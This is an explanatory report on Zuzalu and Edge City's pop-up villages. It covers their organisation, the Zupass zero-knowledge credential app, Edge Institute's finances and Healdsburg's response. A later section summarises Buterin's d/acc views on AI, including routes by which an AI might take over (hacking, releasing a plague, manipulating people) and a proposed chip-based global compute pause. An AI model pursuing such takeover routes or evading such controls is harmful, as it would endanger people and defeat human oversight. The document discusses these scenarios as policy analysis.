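# Edge City and Zuzalu: pop-up villages for d/acc and AI

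## How Zuzalu was planned and run in Montenegro in 2023

Janine Leger and Timour Kosters founded Edge City, an organisation that runs pop-up villages, where a few hundred people live and work in one place for weeks. AI and d/acc (defensive acceleration, the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power) are recurring topics at these villages. The model comes from Zuzalu, which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, held for about 200 residents on the coast of Montenegro from 25 March to 25 May 2023. Kosters helped organise parts of Zuzalu, according to his Devcon conference biography, *Timour Kosters*.

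### The network-state idea and the case for 200 people

In 2022 the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan published *The Network State*. His short definition of a network state is an online community with shared aims that "crowdfunds territory around the world and eventually gains diplomatic recognition" from existing states. His longer definition adds a recognised founder, a moral principle that sets the group apart, a cryptocurrency, and a public census to prove that the community has enough people, income and land to deserve recognition.

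Many people liked the general idea but disputed the details. Hillis, in *Functional local & network sovereignties*, objects to the dependence on territory and diplomacy. Primavera De Filippi, a Harvard scholar who came to Zuzalu, was working on an alternative provisionally called "coordi-nations", which would cooperate with existing states and claim no sovereignty. Mark Lutter, who interviewed Buterin for the Charter Cities Institute podcast during Zuzalu, had doubts about Srinivasan's favourite example, Israel. Its founders had a religion several millennia old and the backing of a superpower, and few internet communities can count on either.

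Buterin thought a group should first ask what it needs. A settlement for longevity research needs laboratories, so it has to stay in one place and gain the support of one government. A roving village might need only six months' notice before it has to move.

Buterin had reviewed Srinivasan's book at length and had written about "crypto cities" in 2021. By the end of 2022 he thought the discussion had stayed theoretical for too long. In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) explains the experiment's size by comparing it with hacker houses and conferences. A hacker house, where programmers live and work together, can last for years but holds ten or twenty people, while a conference draws thousands but is over within a week. Zuzalu would be larger than a hacker house and longer than a conference, but small enough for a few people to organise.

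Vitalik Buterin had separate reasons for making Zuzalu two months long and inviting 200 people. He argued that people treat a week away as a break from their lives, whereas two months is long enough to become their life, and they start doing things with people they did not know before. In Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Discusses The 2-Month Zuzalu Experiment* (2023), he said that ten people will share one activity, while a group of 200 had what he called neighbourhoods.

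### From January to the opening

Work started in January 2023, less than three months before the first guests arrived. A team of four scouted locations and chose Luštica Bay, a resort of apartment villas on the Adriatic. Buterin already knew people in Montenegro who were good at logistics, and the government had given him citizenship on his first visit. The resort is normally expensive, but the team got a lower price by renting a hundred apartments at once in the off-season, when it is usually empty. By February the team had grown to about eight.

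People could attend only by invitation or application. The organisers invited about a dozen "inviters", who each proposed guests from their own circles. The organisers also shared an application form with Ethereum developers (especially those working on zero-knowledge proofs), people in longevity and biotech, and European rationalists, a loose movement concerned with clear reasoning. Buterin later said there were 10 to 20 inviters and that the team accepted most of their suggestions. In Green Pill's *NN Ep:11 Let a Thousand Societies Bloom with Vitalik Buterin* (2026), he said the filter was so strict because he expected the event to become high-profile and wanted to keep out people who would come to push projects or look for investments.

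The team planned only a few things centrally. A local restaurant served a breakfast buffet on a budget of $15 per person per day. The menu loosely followed the diet of Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for his costly attempts to slow his own ageing. The organisers put up a dome for talks and performances. They fitted out a meeting room with good audio-visual equipment and made a web page where any resident could book a slot without asking permission. Residents were soon running whole series of events.

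Soon after the opening, the team also turned an apartment balcony into a gym. Other activities started without a plan. A few people began taking cold plunges every morning, groups cooked for each other, and after a month there was karaoke. Buterin noticed that an activity tended to last only if one person was dedicated to it, as happened with the cold plunges. Healthy food beyond breakfast mostly lacked such a person.

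The usual figure of 200 doesn't include everyone who attended. AKASHA, a foundation that builds social-media software and sent two people, reported up to 200 settlers at a time and 823 members in the main Telegram chat by 23 May. The Bankless host, who stayed for the two months, said 800 or 900 people passed through. A visiting journalist put the number of residents alone at about 300. These numbers are compatible if most of the extra people came for a week or two. The programme encouraged such short stays by giving each week a theme, such as synthetic biology, longevity, network states or AI.

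### Who paid

Vitalik Buterin paid for much of Zuzalu. Lifespan Research Institute's *Zuzalu* identifies him as the main sponsor, and the institute's *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview* credits him with a "substantial part" of the funding. His own essay mentions subsidies for guests who were not rich, but it gives no total and no price for anything except breakfast.

Breakfast for 200 people on all 62 days would have cost roughly $186,000, at $15 each. The journalist paid about $50 a night for a bed and breakfast in a nearby village; at that rate, a hundred apartments for 61 nights would have cost about $305,000. The actual rent may have been quite different, and residents covered part of it by subletting the apartments from the organisers at a discount. How Buterin and the residents split the bill is unknown.

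### How Zupass proves that someone is a resident

The research group 0xPARC built an app, first called the Zuzalu Passport and then Zupass, that let residents show at a door or on a website that they belonged to Zuzalu. Unlike an ordinary login, it did this without revealing who they were. It relied on zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else about it.

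For membership, Zupass used an existing open-source protocol called Semaphore. The steps are these:

1. The resident's app creates two random secret numbers. Semaphore's developers call them the identity nullifier and the identity trapdoor. Only the resident knows them.
2. The app puts both numbers through a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to run backwards. The result is the resident's identity commitment, and it is safe to publish.
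3. The organisers add the commitment to a public list in the form of a Merkle tree. Each commitment is a leaf. A computer hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and goes on until one number is left, the root. Any change to any leaf changes the root.
4. To prove membership, the app generates a proof of the statement "I know two secrets whose commitment is a leaf under this root". The proof gives away neither the secrets nor the position of the leaf.

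A tree for 200 residents needs eight levels of pairing, because seven levels give only 2⁷ = 128 leaves. Eight levels give 2⁸ = 256, so 56 leaves are empty. Suppose a resident called Ana has leaf 137. To compute the root from her leaf, her app needs eight other numbers, one for each level: the leaf next to hers, then the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up the tree. The app does this computation inside the proof, so a doorkeeper who checks the proof learns that the result was the right root but can't tell which leaf it started from. Ana could be any of the 200 residents. The empty leaves don't make her more anonymous, because they belong to no one.

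Zuzalu's real trees were probably much deeper. *ZuzaluOracle*, by Tyneway and Odysseas.eth, is a contract for checking the proofs on a blockchain, with separate trees for participants, residents, visitors and organisers. The depth of each tree is adjustable, so the code does not show what depth Zuzalu used. But the contract takes proofs in the format of Semaphore's third version, which normally came with depths from 16 to 32. At depth 16, a tree has room for 65,536 people, and Ana's app would need sixteen numbers for the climb. The extra depth would not hide her any better, because that depends on how many real people are in the tree.

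Voting raises a further problem, because an anonymous resident could vote fifty times. Zupoll, the polling app that ran on Zupass, dealt with this by means of a one-time tag. For each poll the app computes

tag = hash(poll number, identity nullifier)

and the proof guarantees that the identity nullifier in this formula belongs to the same leaf. If Ana votes twice in poll 7, the same tag turns up twice and Zupoll rejects the second vote. In poll 8 she gets a new tag, and without her secret nobody can connect it with the old one. Residents also had Zucast, a message board on which each of them could hold one numbered account.

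This scheme does not prevent vote selling. Ana can show a buyer her secret, and the buyer can then recompute the tag and find her ballot. 0xPARC's *What's Possible With the Zuzalu Passport?* (2023) acknowledges the risk of collusion and points to a system named MACI as a remedy, but suggests starting without it. The organisers control the list, so they could add a leaf for a person who does not exist and use it to vote. A thief who gets Ana's secret can act as Ana, and Semaphore's developers warn that reusing one identity across groups puts all of those groups at risk. Residents can also lose their anonymity in ordinary ways. A unanimous poll reveals how everybody voted, an anonymous post may contain a detail that only one resident could know, and the doorkeeper can see Ana's face.

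Zupass remained in use after the village ended. A funding application on Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source projects, lists tools that outside developers had made with it, including polls, forums, games and access control for events. 0xPARC later widened the app from membership to signed data of any kind, though its *Developer Docs* still use event ticketing as the common example. According to the profile *Zupass* in the directory of Srinivasan's Network School, several other events have adopted it and the 0xPARC Foundation maintains it as open-source software. By 2026, then, it was mainly a private way to handle tickets and credentials. This is useful but much narrower than Buterin's hope, voiced during Zuzalu, that such tools would let whole societies digitise without losing their privacy.

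### Buterin's verdict, and the charge of elitism

In his October 2023 essay, Buterin concluded that the format worked. People came, almost all of them reported enjoying it, and nobody voted no in a poll on whether they would come to another Zuzalu. This is weak evidence, since the organisers had selected the attendees and subsidised many of them, and anyone who disliked the place could leave. His case for the village as a test bed is stronger. Zupass began as clunky hackathon software, and two months of complaints from daily users made it noticeably better.

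Buterin's community had long wanted crypto payments, but they stayed rare at Zuzalu. A local delivery business accepted stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency), and many residents used it. Inside the village, people mostly gave each other things for free. Buterin told Lutter that Zuzalu was big enough to be a community but not yet an economy. Nobody considered governing it through a DAO, an organisation that runs by rules on a blockchain.

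He was harsher about the theme weeks. He told Bankless that colleges teach courses in parallel because people remember what they encounter repeatedly, whereas Zuzalu's residents got an overload of synthetic biology and then no more of it. The weeks also drew crowds whose interests differed from the residents', especially for the network-state events. "The tribes did not mesh," he said. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), he later recommended a college at a quarter of the usual intensity, with agreed hours and days when no events take place.

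According to Buterin, no country supplied more than a third of the attendees, but he conceded that Ethereum people clearly outnumbered everyone else. Many attendees were young, and roughly a third were already digital nomads. Few families with children came, and those that did stayed only a few days. The subsidies brought in people without much money, but Buterin described them as "still quite elite in terms of their social connections".

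An agency story, published in The Star as *Welcome to Zuzalu, the pop-up city inhabited by billionaires* (2023), described hundreds of "hand-picked people" and raised the question of whether this was another case of an elite obsessed with eternal youth. A fuller version in The Vibes, under the same headline, likened the atmosphere to a vacation club for the ultrarich. The word "billionaires" fits badly with the discounts and the $50 bed and breakfast, but "hand-picked" is accurate, and the organisers describe their method in much the same way.

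Buterin's answer is that good diversity means deliberately building bridges between groups that would "otherwise not care for each other", rather than representing all of society. He wrote this about the dominance of Ethereum, and it is a reasonable defence there, since getting cryptographers to meet biologists requires inviting both. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about class, because when a dozen well-connected people hand out the invitations, the guests will tend to be people they know, whatever their field. On the last day, Buterin said that the warmth between the Ethereum and synthetic biology groups had not yet led to anything substantive. He was more hopeful about some longevity people who had formed ties with Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone in Honduras.

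Attendees' accounts support parts of both views. The Lifespan journalist found little boasting and almost no hierarchy, with refugees and start-up founders talking as equals over breakfast. He also saw well-meaning people nearly lose their tempers with each other over misunderstandings, and expected more of that if such a village grew larger or lasted longer. His institute campaigns for longevity research and two of its staff helped to lead a workshop there, so he was not a neutral observer. The AKASHA team also enjoyed themselves, but complained that communication was scattered across a noisy Telegram group and several Discord chats. Jessica Hamzelou, who came in early May to report for *MIT Technology Review*, met friendly, optimistic people with "longevity" stickers and a plan for a new jurisdiction that would speed up anti-ageing drugs. Her account might have been different if she had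 come in another week. None of these witnesses was a local resident of the bay or an applicant the organisers had turned down.

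## How Edge City sets up and pays for a village in Healdsburg

Edge City's two founders had both worked on Zuzalu. Janine Leger co-created it and had also led the public-goods funding team at Gitcoin. Timour Kosters had spent ten years building and investing in start-ups, including the online art marketplace Artsy, and was most recently a partner at Seed Club Ventures, according to the notes to *Janine Leger & Timour Kosters*, an interview on the podcast RadicalxChange(s). By early 2024 they had run a one-week event in Denver and were preparing a month-long village, Edge Esmeralda, in Healdsburg, California. The town has about 11,000 people and is in wine country, an hour and a half north of San Francisco. In April the Healdsburg Tribune named a third leader, the former Google engineer Gary Sheng, but the organisation's 2024 tax return does not list him among its officers and directors.

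The second half of the village's name comes from Devon Zuegel, whose Esmeralda Land Company wants to build a permanent town nearby. Towns take years to build, and founders discover mistakes, such as a badly placed square, too late to fix them. Zuegel (2024) therefore used the month in Healdsburg as a prototype. She wanted to learn how far apart buildings can be and still feel close on foot, which restaurant layouts and acoustics suit a big shared dinner, and how to keep the talks at expert level with children around. Her model was Chautauqua, a small town in New York State where she used to visit her grandmother and which puts on lectures and concerts for nine weeks every summer.

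The partnership gave Edge City a second group of people to invite, since Zuegel's project already had followers. It also tied the village to a property venture. The Healdsburg Tribune has since described the event as part of Zuegel's effort to "pre-market" her town.

### Using a town that already exists

At Zuzalu, the organisers rented a hundred apartments in one resort and sublet them. In Healdsburg, they left lodging mostly to the participants, who stayed in hotels, Airbnbs and rented houses all over town, with Hotel Trio as the main hub. This spared the organisers a large bill and the risk of paying for empty rooms, but a month there cost participants more than the ticket because they paid for lodging separately.

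The organisers chose venues along the Foss Creek Pathway, a walking and cycling trail, so that nobody would need a car. They called the trail "serendipity lane" because people would run into each other there between sessions. In 2024 the main workspaces were CraftWork, a co-working business, and The Loft, a building the organisers took over completely. Talks and workshops took place in the theatre, hotels and other local venues. By 2026 the village had a hub on Healdsburg Avenue with at least three rooms for 100 people each, according to Edge Esmeralda's *Venues*.

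Dinner was the one fixed part of the day. Everyone could meet each night at various restaurants around town, and on Sundays the whole village had a bigger dinner at a special venue. For many people the Sunday dinner marked the start or end of their stay. Zuzalu's shared meal had been breakfast. Kosters, in *Case Study*, attributes the change to the time zone, because people on Pacific time want their mornings free for work and calls. He also says it took "quite a bit of work" to persuade restaurants to change how they cooked, for example by leaving out seed oils.

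Most of the rest of the programme came from an open calendar, where any ticket holder could add a session. Zuegel counted 551 sessions in 2024, or about 19 a day. Attendees organised 93% of them and the team organised the rest. The sessions had 167 hosts, only about one in eight of the 1,300 participants. The event also had 25 tracks led by experts, who probably count as attendees. If so, people the organisers had recruited planned part of the 93% in advance.

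The stay was long enough that, unlike at a conference, a speaker was usually still in town days or weeks after a session, so people who liked it could ask for another. Kosters also noticed that participants who helped organise something reported enjoying the month more. He thinks this is because contributing makes people feel connected, but it may also be that people who are already having a good time are more likely to offer a workshop.

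Families were much more visible than at Zuzalu. About 80 children attended in 2024, and participants ranged in age from six weeks to 86 years. The organisers offered childcare and children's activities, and in 2025 there was a day camp on a farm. Kosters had been unsure how having children there would work, but he came to see it as one of the best parts of the event, because children playing at dinner made it easier for adults to start talking.

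In 2025 the organisers added residencies, which are small groups within the village that work on their own projects. Kosters had planned for 10 to 20 people in each. The venture-capital firm Long Journey Ventures partnered on a 14-member residency, and the digital-identity project World partnered on another for developers building apps on its software. A third group, the Edge City Fellowship, paid all costs for seven people aged 18 to 25.

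Kosters names two main faults in the first year. The team took care of people who arrived in the first two weeks but then became too busy to do the same for later arrivals. Someone who came in week four found that "the vibe had already been set" and did not know how to join in. For 2025, he planned to have each week's participants help welcome the next group.

The other fault comes from the open calendar. The village depends on people offering sessions, but the programme becomes overwhelming if everyone does. Kosters wanted to give people other things to do, such as mentoring or leading small discussions. He does not propose limiting the number of sessions, and informal roles alone seem unlikely to reduce it. The 2025 event had fewer tracks, but its organisers did not publish a session count, so it is unclear whether there were fewer sessions.

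### How many people came

The organisers' published numbers look like a decline after the first year:

| Year | Dates | Organisers' count | Tracks | Full-month ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2–30 June | about 1,300 participants, about 200 for the whole month | 25 | about $500–2,000 |
| 2025 | 24 May–21 June | 850+ "residents across the month" | 15 | about $1,120–2,240 |
| 2026 | 30 May–27 June | no total published | no total published | over $2,500 |

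The first two counts measure different things. The 1,300 includes anyone who came, even for a day. Edge Esmeralda's *Month in Review* (2025) reports "850+ residents" from 66 countries but doesn't define a resident. The term is unlikely to mean people who stayed all four weeks, because that would be four times as many full-length stays as in 2024, but it may exclude day visitors. Zuegel later told the Tribune that the event draws more than 1,000 attendees each summer, which fits the 2025 figure only if at least 150 non-residents also came.

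Local ticket sales make the comparison even harder. More than 200 locals bought cheap tickets in 2024. In 2025 the organisers charged locals several times as much, so they may have lost many of these buyers even if just as many people came from elsewhere.

A better measure would be the number of people in the village on an average day, which can be roughly estimated for 2024. Over 29 days, the 200 full-time residents account for 200 × 29 = 5,800 person-days. If the other 1,100 people stayed four days on average, they added 4,400 person-days, which gives an average of about 350 people a day. If they stayed a week, the average is about 470. These lengths of stay are guesses, but any plausible guess gives an average far below 1,300.

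The organisers do not appear to have published results for 2026 comparable to those of earlier years, but the Congress for the New Urbanism (CNU) confirmed in August that the event had taken place for a third year in a row. Edge Esmeralda's *Preview of the Environments of Tomorrow Week* (2026) announced 25 confirmed sessions for the last week alone, on housing, new towns and schools. The plan put talks in the late afternoon and left most of the day free, which is a lighter timetable than in 2024.

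### What the 2024 tax return shows

Kosters says that at Edge Esmeralda, "event tickets and partnerships cover costs." The 2024 tax return of Edge Institute Inc, the charity behind Edge City, allows a partial check of this claim. The figures below come from Siviq, a website that republishes data from US charity filings.

| Edge Institute, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,373,114 |
| Event income | $459,542 |
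| Investment and other losses | −$31,119 |
| **Total revenue** | **$1,801,537** |
| Event costs | $690,012 |
| Other expenses | $309,001 |
| **Total expenses** | **$999,013** |
| **Surplus** | **$802,524** |

Event income covered about 67% of event costs. That is the most favourable figure, because event costs exclude travel ($82,000) and most outside services ($128,000), which probably went largely into the villages. Event income covered 49% of everything the charity spent on its programmes and 46% of its total expenses, so tickets alone did not pay for the villages. Kosters's sentence can still be right if "partnerships" includes sponsors whose money the charity recorded as contributions. He was also writing only about Healdsburg, while the return combines it with work in Thailand and Argentina.

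The donations closed the gap and left a surplus of $802,524. More than half of their value came in cryptocurrency. The charity lists four such gifts, of $520,180, $205,312, $50,000 and $10,534, which add up to $786,026. Elsewhere in the return, it reports total non-cash gifts of $520,180, the same amount as the largest gift, so whoever filled in the form probably overlooked the other three.

At the end of the year the charity held $872,108 in cryptocurrency, about 88% of its assets, and only $116,819 in cash. It owed $186,404, which it could pay only by selling some of the cryptocurrency or bringing in new money. If the cryptocurrency had halved in price, the charity would have lost more than half of its $802,524 in net assets. Choosing to hold donated coins is risky for an organisation that has to book venues months ahead.

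The public copy of the return omits the donors' names but shows that $1,045,992, or 57% of all gifts and event income, came from "disqualified persons". The term covers large donors, the people who run a charity, and their families, and does not imply wrongdoing. A small group therefore provided most of the money, but the return does not make clear whether they were mainly outside donors or insiders.

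The charity reported no employees and 40 volunteers. Kosters received $44,000 as secretary, while Leger, the president, worked full time without pay. The board had three voting members, and the charity disclosed that Leger is married to one of the directors, Justin Mares.

Some of the charity's statements about its work are hard to reconcile with other figures. It reports "over 9,000 participants" in three villages, but only about 1,300 came to Healdsburg and about 800 to the village in Thailand. The remaining 6,900 or so must have been at Crecimiento in Argentina, which Edge City only "helped incubate". The charity also says it supported more than 150 builders and scholars with grants and resources, yet it reported zero grants paid and $135,573 in grants still owed.

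The return may also be missing part of the income. The Healdsburg Tribune (2024) reported sales of 150 month-long tickets at $2,000 or more and over 200 local tickets at $200. Those two groups alone would have brought in around $340,000, which leaves only $120,000 for hundreds of shorter passes in Healdsburg and all the tickets in Thailand. Discounts could explain some of this, or a partner may have collected part of the ticket money. Zuegel's own charity, Adventureland Institute, trades as Esmeralda Institute, and one of its returns on Siviq lists $1,142,960 in contributions. It is unknown whether any of that came from the village.

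This was also the charity's first return. The charity was formed in 2024, so the return leaves out earlier income and spending. Siviq has no later returns for it. A single start-up year with one very large gift is weak evidence of whether the villages can support themselves, especially as ticket prices have since risen considerably.

### Sponsors and small grants

The organisers name many partners but do not disclose what each one pays. In 2025 Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised internet technology, hosted a summit on neurotechnology. The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, co-hosted a week for academics who study crypto. The residencies carried the names of Long Journey Ventures and World. A partner may give Edge City cash, pay for its own guests or organise a programme, and only the cash would appear as income.

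Impala's *Edge Institute Inc*, a profile on a charity-data website, lists the Garland E Wood Foundation, the Edward Charles Foundation and Inflection Grants as grant-makers that have funded the charity. It gives the largest grant in 2024 as a little over $38,000. If that is correct, these institutions matter much less as funders than the person or company that gave half a million dollars in cryptocurrency.

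Some money goes to young people in the village. Besides the seven fellows, Edge Esmeralda (2025) announced five "First Inflection Grantees" in June 2025, with early-stage projects in health, climate, biotech and materials. The World residency also gave bounties to three projects. These sums are probably small compared with the cost of the event. Given the price of tickets and hotels, the free month may be worth more to a 20-year-old than the grant.

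### How Healdsburg received the village

Many residents were suspicious before the first event. Richard Burg, a 79-year-old activist, thought, "Oh, we're being colonized." Others suspected a cult or a scam. The organisers' website, full of terms like "solarpunk" and "unconference", added to the suspicion, and the Healdsburg Tribune reported that some locals called it "word salad". Readers also worried about parking, and one asked whether the visitors had any idea what life in Healdsburg was like for Latino or middle-income residents. Bohemian's *Futuristic ‘Popup Village’ Calls Healdsburg Home for June* reported that local critics thought the organisers were out of touch and often cited several recent violent crimes on the Foss Creek Pathway.

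Leger answered that Edge City wanted to help improve the town, not "come and use Healdsburg". She and Zuegel held an open house the day before the programme began. They invited residents to a picnic on the plaza every Thursday and arranged for participants to help a local charity, Farm to Pantry, with its harvests. In Sonoma Magazine's *A Temporary Village Is Popping Up in Healdsburg*, Zuegel said the team had prioritised talking to at least one local every day for months. Sonoma County residents could also attend the whole programme for about $200, while outsiders paid around $2,000.

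The expected crowds did not come. At the end of June the mayor said he had noticed no effect on his daily life, and the city manager said that on most days he did not notice the visitors. This fits the estimate of 350 to 470 people a day, about 3 or 4% of the town's population. Use of the town's shared Bird bikes tripled, by Zuegel's count.

Burg ended up hosting sessions himself. Some events disappointed him, but he praised a men's healing group. Jim Heid, who owns CraftWork, enjoyed the visitors' optimism and said that many businesses, presumably including his own, had profited. But he said a few had found the flexible schedule chaotic because organisers added or cancelled sessions at the last minute. He thought spontaneity should not hurt businesses that were "trying to be good hosts". Kosters praises the open calendar that led to this complaint, but does not include the complaint in his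 list of faults.

Edge City offered locals the $200 ticket only in 2024. In 2025 they got 10% off the normal price instead, so a month cost them roughly $1,000 to $2,000. A weekday pass cost $205, more than a local had paid for all of June 2024. Zuegel told the Healdsburg Tribune (2025) that residents had asked to be part of everything, especially the meals, and that the new price reflected full access. That doesn't explain why the organisers stopped selling the cheap ticket without meals. They offered scholarships, and a free month to anyone who hosted a visiting scholar or builder at home. In 2026 a month cost locals more than $2,500 even after the discount, but they could attend for free on Wednesdays.

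## What the villages do on d/acc and AI, and how to judge it

Buterin introduced d/acc in his essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, six months after Zuzalu closed. The investor Marc Andreessen had just published a manifesto for faster technological progress driven by markets. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but thought that people have to choose which technologies to speed up, because the pursuit of profit will not lead to good choices.

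### Technology that does the work of mountains

Some technologies make it easier to attack people, and others make it easier for people to protect themselves. Buterin argues that easy defence also makes societies freer. Mountains make Switzerland hard to invade, which is partly why it can leave so much power to its cantons. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant danger or a ruler who offers protection and then stays in charge permanently.

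He lists four kinds of defence:

| Kind | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disasters, broken supply chains | Local self-sufficiency, satellite internet |
| Biological | Pandemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where people easily agree who the attacker is | Secure chips, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Information | Deception, where people may not agree who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets |

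People agree on who did wrong when a thief empties someone's digital wallet, but they disagree about which posts are misleading. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, therefore favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve.

The idea of speeding up protective technology first is older than d/acc. Researchers in Oxford wrote about it in 2022 as "differential technology development", and Buterin says d/acc is a rebranding of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He adds the condition that protection must not put a small group in charge. For example, a vaccine that any hospital can make from a public recipe meets this condition better than one whose recipe a single company keeps secret.

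*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, describes Buterin's essay as combining many ideas that people often think are in tension. This breadth helps bring people together, but it also makes the d/acc label easy to claim. In *d/acc* (2025), an update that Janine Leger reviewed before publication, Buterin added technologies that help people "thrive" as well as survive, such as anti-ageing medicine and brain–computer interfaces. With these included, most of what people discuss at a pop-up village could count as d/acc.

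Gitcoin's *d acc ecosystem funding and mapping defensive tech* proposes stricter criteria. Funders should ask which threat a technology defends against, how likely that threat is, whether the technology would also help attackers, and whether enough people will use it. Wide use matters for encryption, for example, which makes a single user slightly safer but changes security for everyone once everyone has it.

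### Can defence keep up with AI?

Buterin thinks AI differs from other technologies because it could become a new kind of mind that overtakes humans. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10% on average. He was also afraid that AI surveillance would let a few hundred people control a whole country, so he was wary of proposals for a single world organisation to build superintelligence. In all nine small online polls he ran, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to giving anyone a monopoly.

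He didn't trust competition between many AIs either, since the strongest could improve itself and become far more capable than the rest. His preferred path in 2023 was to build AI as a tool with human feedback at every step, then connect it more and more closely to human brains. He admitted that the later stages, which include uploading minds to computers, "get weird".

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who argued that if artificial general intelligence is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences. Governments would also have to slow down the dangerous work, and his first essay had no specific plan for that.

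Buterin's examples of past success make the objection stronger. Smog and the hole in the ozone layer did damage for years while people worked out what to do. A superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no time for a second attempt. Strong defence in one field also does little for another; securing computers, for example, doesn't stop an airborne virus.

In 2025 Buterin accepted much of this and said which rules he would support. He would start with legal liability for the people who use, offer or develop AI. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and does catastrophic harm with it. This would give a laboratory a reason to secure its equipment in advance.

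If that were not enough, he would want a way to pause AI worldwide:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, the chip needs signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every machine, so nobody can keep one data centre running without allowing all of them to run.

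The aim is to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Over two years, a 90% cut would leave developers with about ten weeks' worth of normal computing, and a 99% cut would leave them with about one week's worth.

Cutting computing power would delay AI less if developers learned to do more with less. Buterin argued against a California bill that covered models costing over $100 million to train by pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model for only $6 million. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cancel out a 90% cut in computing power. He replies that computing power matters most in the early versions of a new type of AI, which is when a pause would be most useful. But he accepts that both liability and the pause are stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

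The d/acc technologies are supposed to be ready by then. An AI might try to take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people, and each route has a matching kind of defence. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on a slowdown, which supports the critics' main point that defence has no chance without one if AI advances quickly. Governments would have to agree on that slowdown, and Buterin expects them to exempt their militaries from safety rules, although he considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. The hardware scheme is meant to make such exemptions difficult.

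### Why do this in a village?

Buterin argues for small communities mostly because they can test new tools. Many tools for biological and information defence act on groups, so a trial with one volunteer can't show whether they work. He thinks crypto communities suit such trials because their members like trying new things and already meet often, both online and in person. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* he adds that a radical idea does less damage if its supporters try it in a small place first.

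This is a good argument for air filters and voting software. It is weaker for controlling superintelligent AI, because large companies own the most powerful models, and a few hundred people in a small town have no say over them.

Zuzalu had an AI week, but the clearest record of anyone discussing AI risk at the village is a chart of people's AI timelines, which Buterin reprinted in 2025 to show how widely they differ. No research paper or tool on AI risk appears to have come out of the two months. Buterin credits Zuzalu with Zupass, which he uses as an example of cyber defence in practice, but not with the idea of d/acc.

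### A test for what comes out

Village organisers tend to describe talks, gadgets and grants with the same enthusiasm. It helps to ask whether the work led to a talk, a prototype, a funded project, or a published result that outsiders can check or use, and then whether it would have happened without the village.

In November 2024, the Devcon conference held a one-day summit on d/acc, where Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024). He was delighted that people from very different fields became interested in each other's work. Villages promise this too, but in his view Devcon achieved it in a day. A month-long village should therefore offer something that takes weeks, such as the same people using a new tool every day.

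The cryptography and design group Cursive is a fairly good example. At Edge City's village in Chiang Mai, Thailand, people used its app to find shared interests without revealing their full lists. In a simple version of the method, Ana and Ben each answer four questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Her answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and his are 0, 0, 1, 1. Multiplying them pair by pair gives 0, 0, 1, 1, so they share the last two interests. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer do the multiplication while the answers stay encrypted, and Ana and Ben decrypt only the result. Ana can still work out that Ben said no to the first question, because she said yes, but she learns nothing about his answer to the second, to which she said no.

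This was a working prototype. A village suits it because people keep meeting, though a large conference would also have had plenty of strangers looking for common interests. Edge City says Cursive worked with it to "iterate on" Cursive's tools, which suggests the village improved a project that would have existed anyway.

### The 2025 programme in Healdsburg

For Edge Esmeralda 2025, the organisers gave each week a theme and invited outsiders to propose tracks, experiments and residencies. According to Edge Esmeralda, a host who wanted closed sessions had to let anyone apply and also put on something for the whole village.

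Aleksandra Smilek and Lou de Kerhuelvez, who founded the organisation NODES, hosted d/acc week from 2 to 6 June. They planned shared workspaces, philosophical salons and "speculative builds". The organisers later reported sessions on privacy, defence and distributed infrastructure, and a salon on machine consciousness with the AI researcher Joscha Bach. They reported no tools or papers from the week. The most concrete result was the launch of a grant programme, SHIFT Grants, which could have been done online.

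The Cosmos Institute, led by Brendan McCord, ran the Truth-Seeking AI track from 26 to 29 May. Participants discussed how ideas from philosophy, such as testing claims by trying to prove them false, could guide the design of AI. On the last day they held a hackathon to build tools that support human judgement. Of all the tracks, this was the closest to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Edge Esmeralda's review of the month describes the track's themes but none of the tools from the hackathon, so it counts as talks and perhaps some prototypes, which a university could also have hosted.

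The Cybernetic Society Summit on 15 June covered distributed machine learning, where computers in many places train a model together, and AI that protects users' data. The hosts included the investment group Cyberfund and the company Gensyn. Distributed training could stop a few companies from controlling AI, which is one of d/acc's two aims. It could also undermine the other aim, defence, because Buterin's pause works only if most computing power is in industrial machines with the special chip. He has complained that many supporters of "decentralized AI" pay too little attention to defence.

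Several experiments ran outside these tracks. Ben James built a small data centre powered by solar panels and batteries, and residents contributed hardware to it. A team called Harmonica used AI to moderate written discussions and find out what residents thought about human flourishing. Both prototypes benefited from being in a village, because James needed people with computing jobs to run and Harmonica needed a group whose views it could collect.

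Keoni Gandall set up a home-made biology laboratory, ran DNA tests and helped produce loaves of gene-edited, grape-flavoured bread. Cheap laboratories could help people make tests and vaccines locally, but they could also make it cheaper to produce something dangerous. Buterin includes easier bioengineering among his reasons to expect more pandemics. Gitcoin's question about whether a technology helps attackers is much harder to answer for a cheap laboratory than for an air filter.

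One of the seven Edge City fellows, Jason Hausenloy, worked on AI policy. According to Edge Esmeralda, he was writing about how American conservatives were responding to superintelligence. Such writing can be published, but he could have done it without a village, although the fellowship did give him a free month to work on it.

### How much of it was AI safety?

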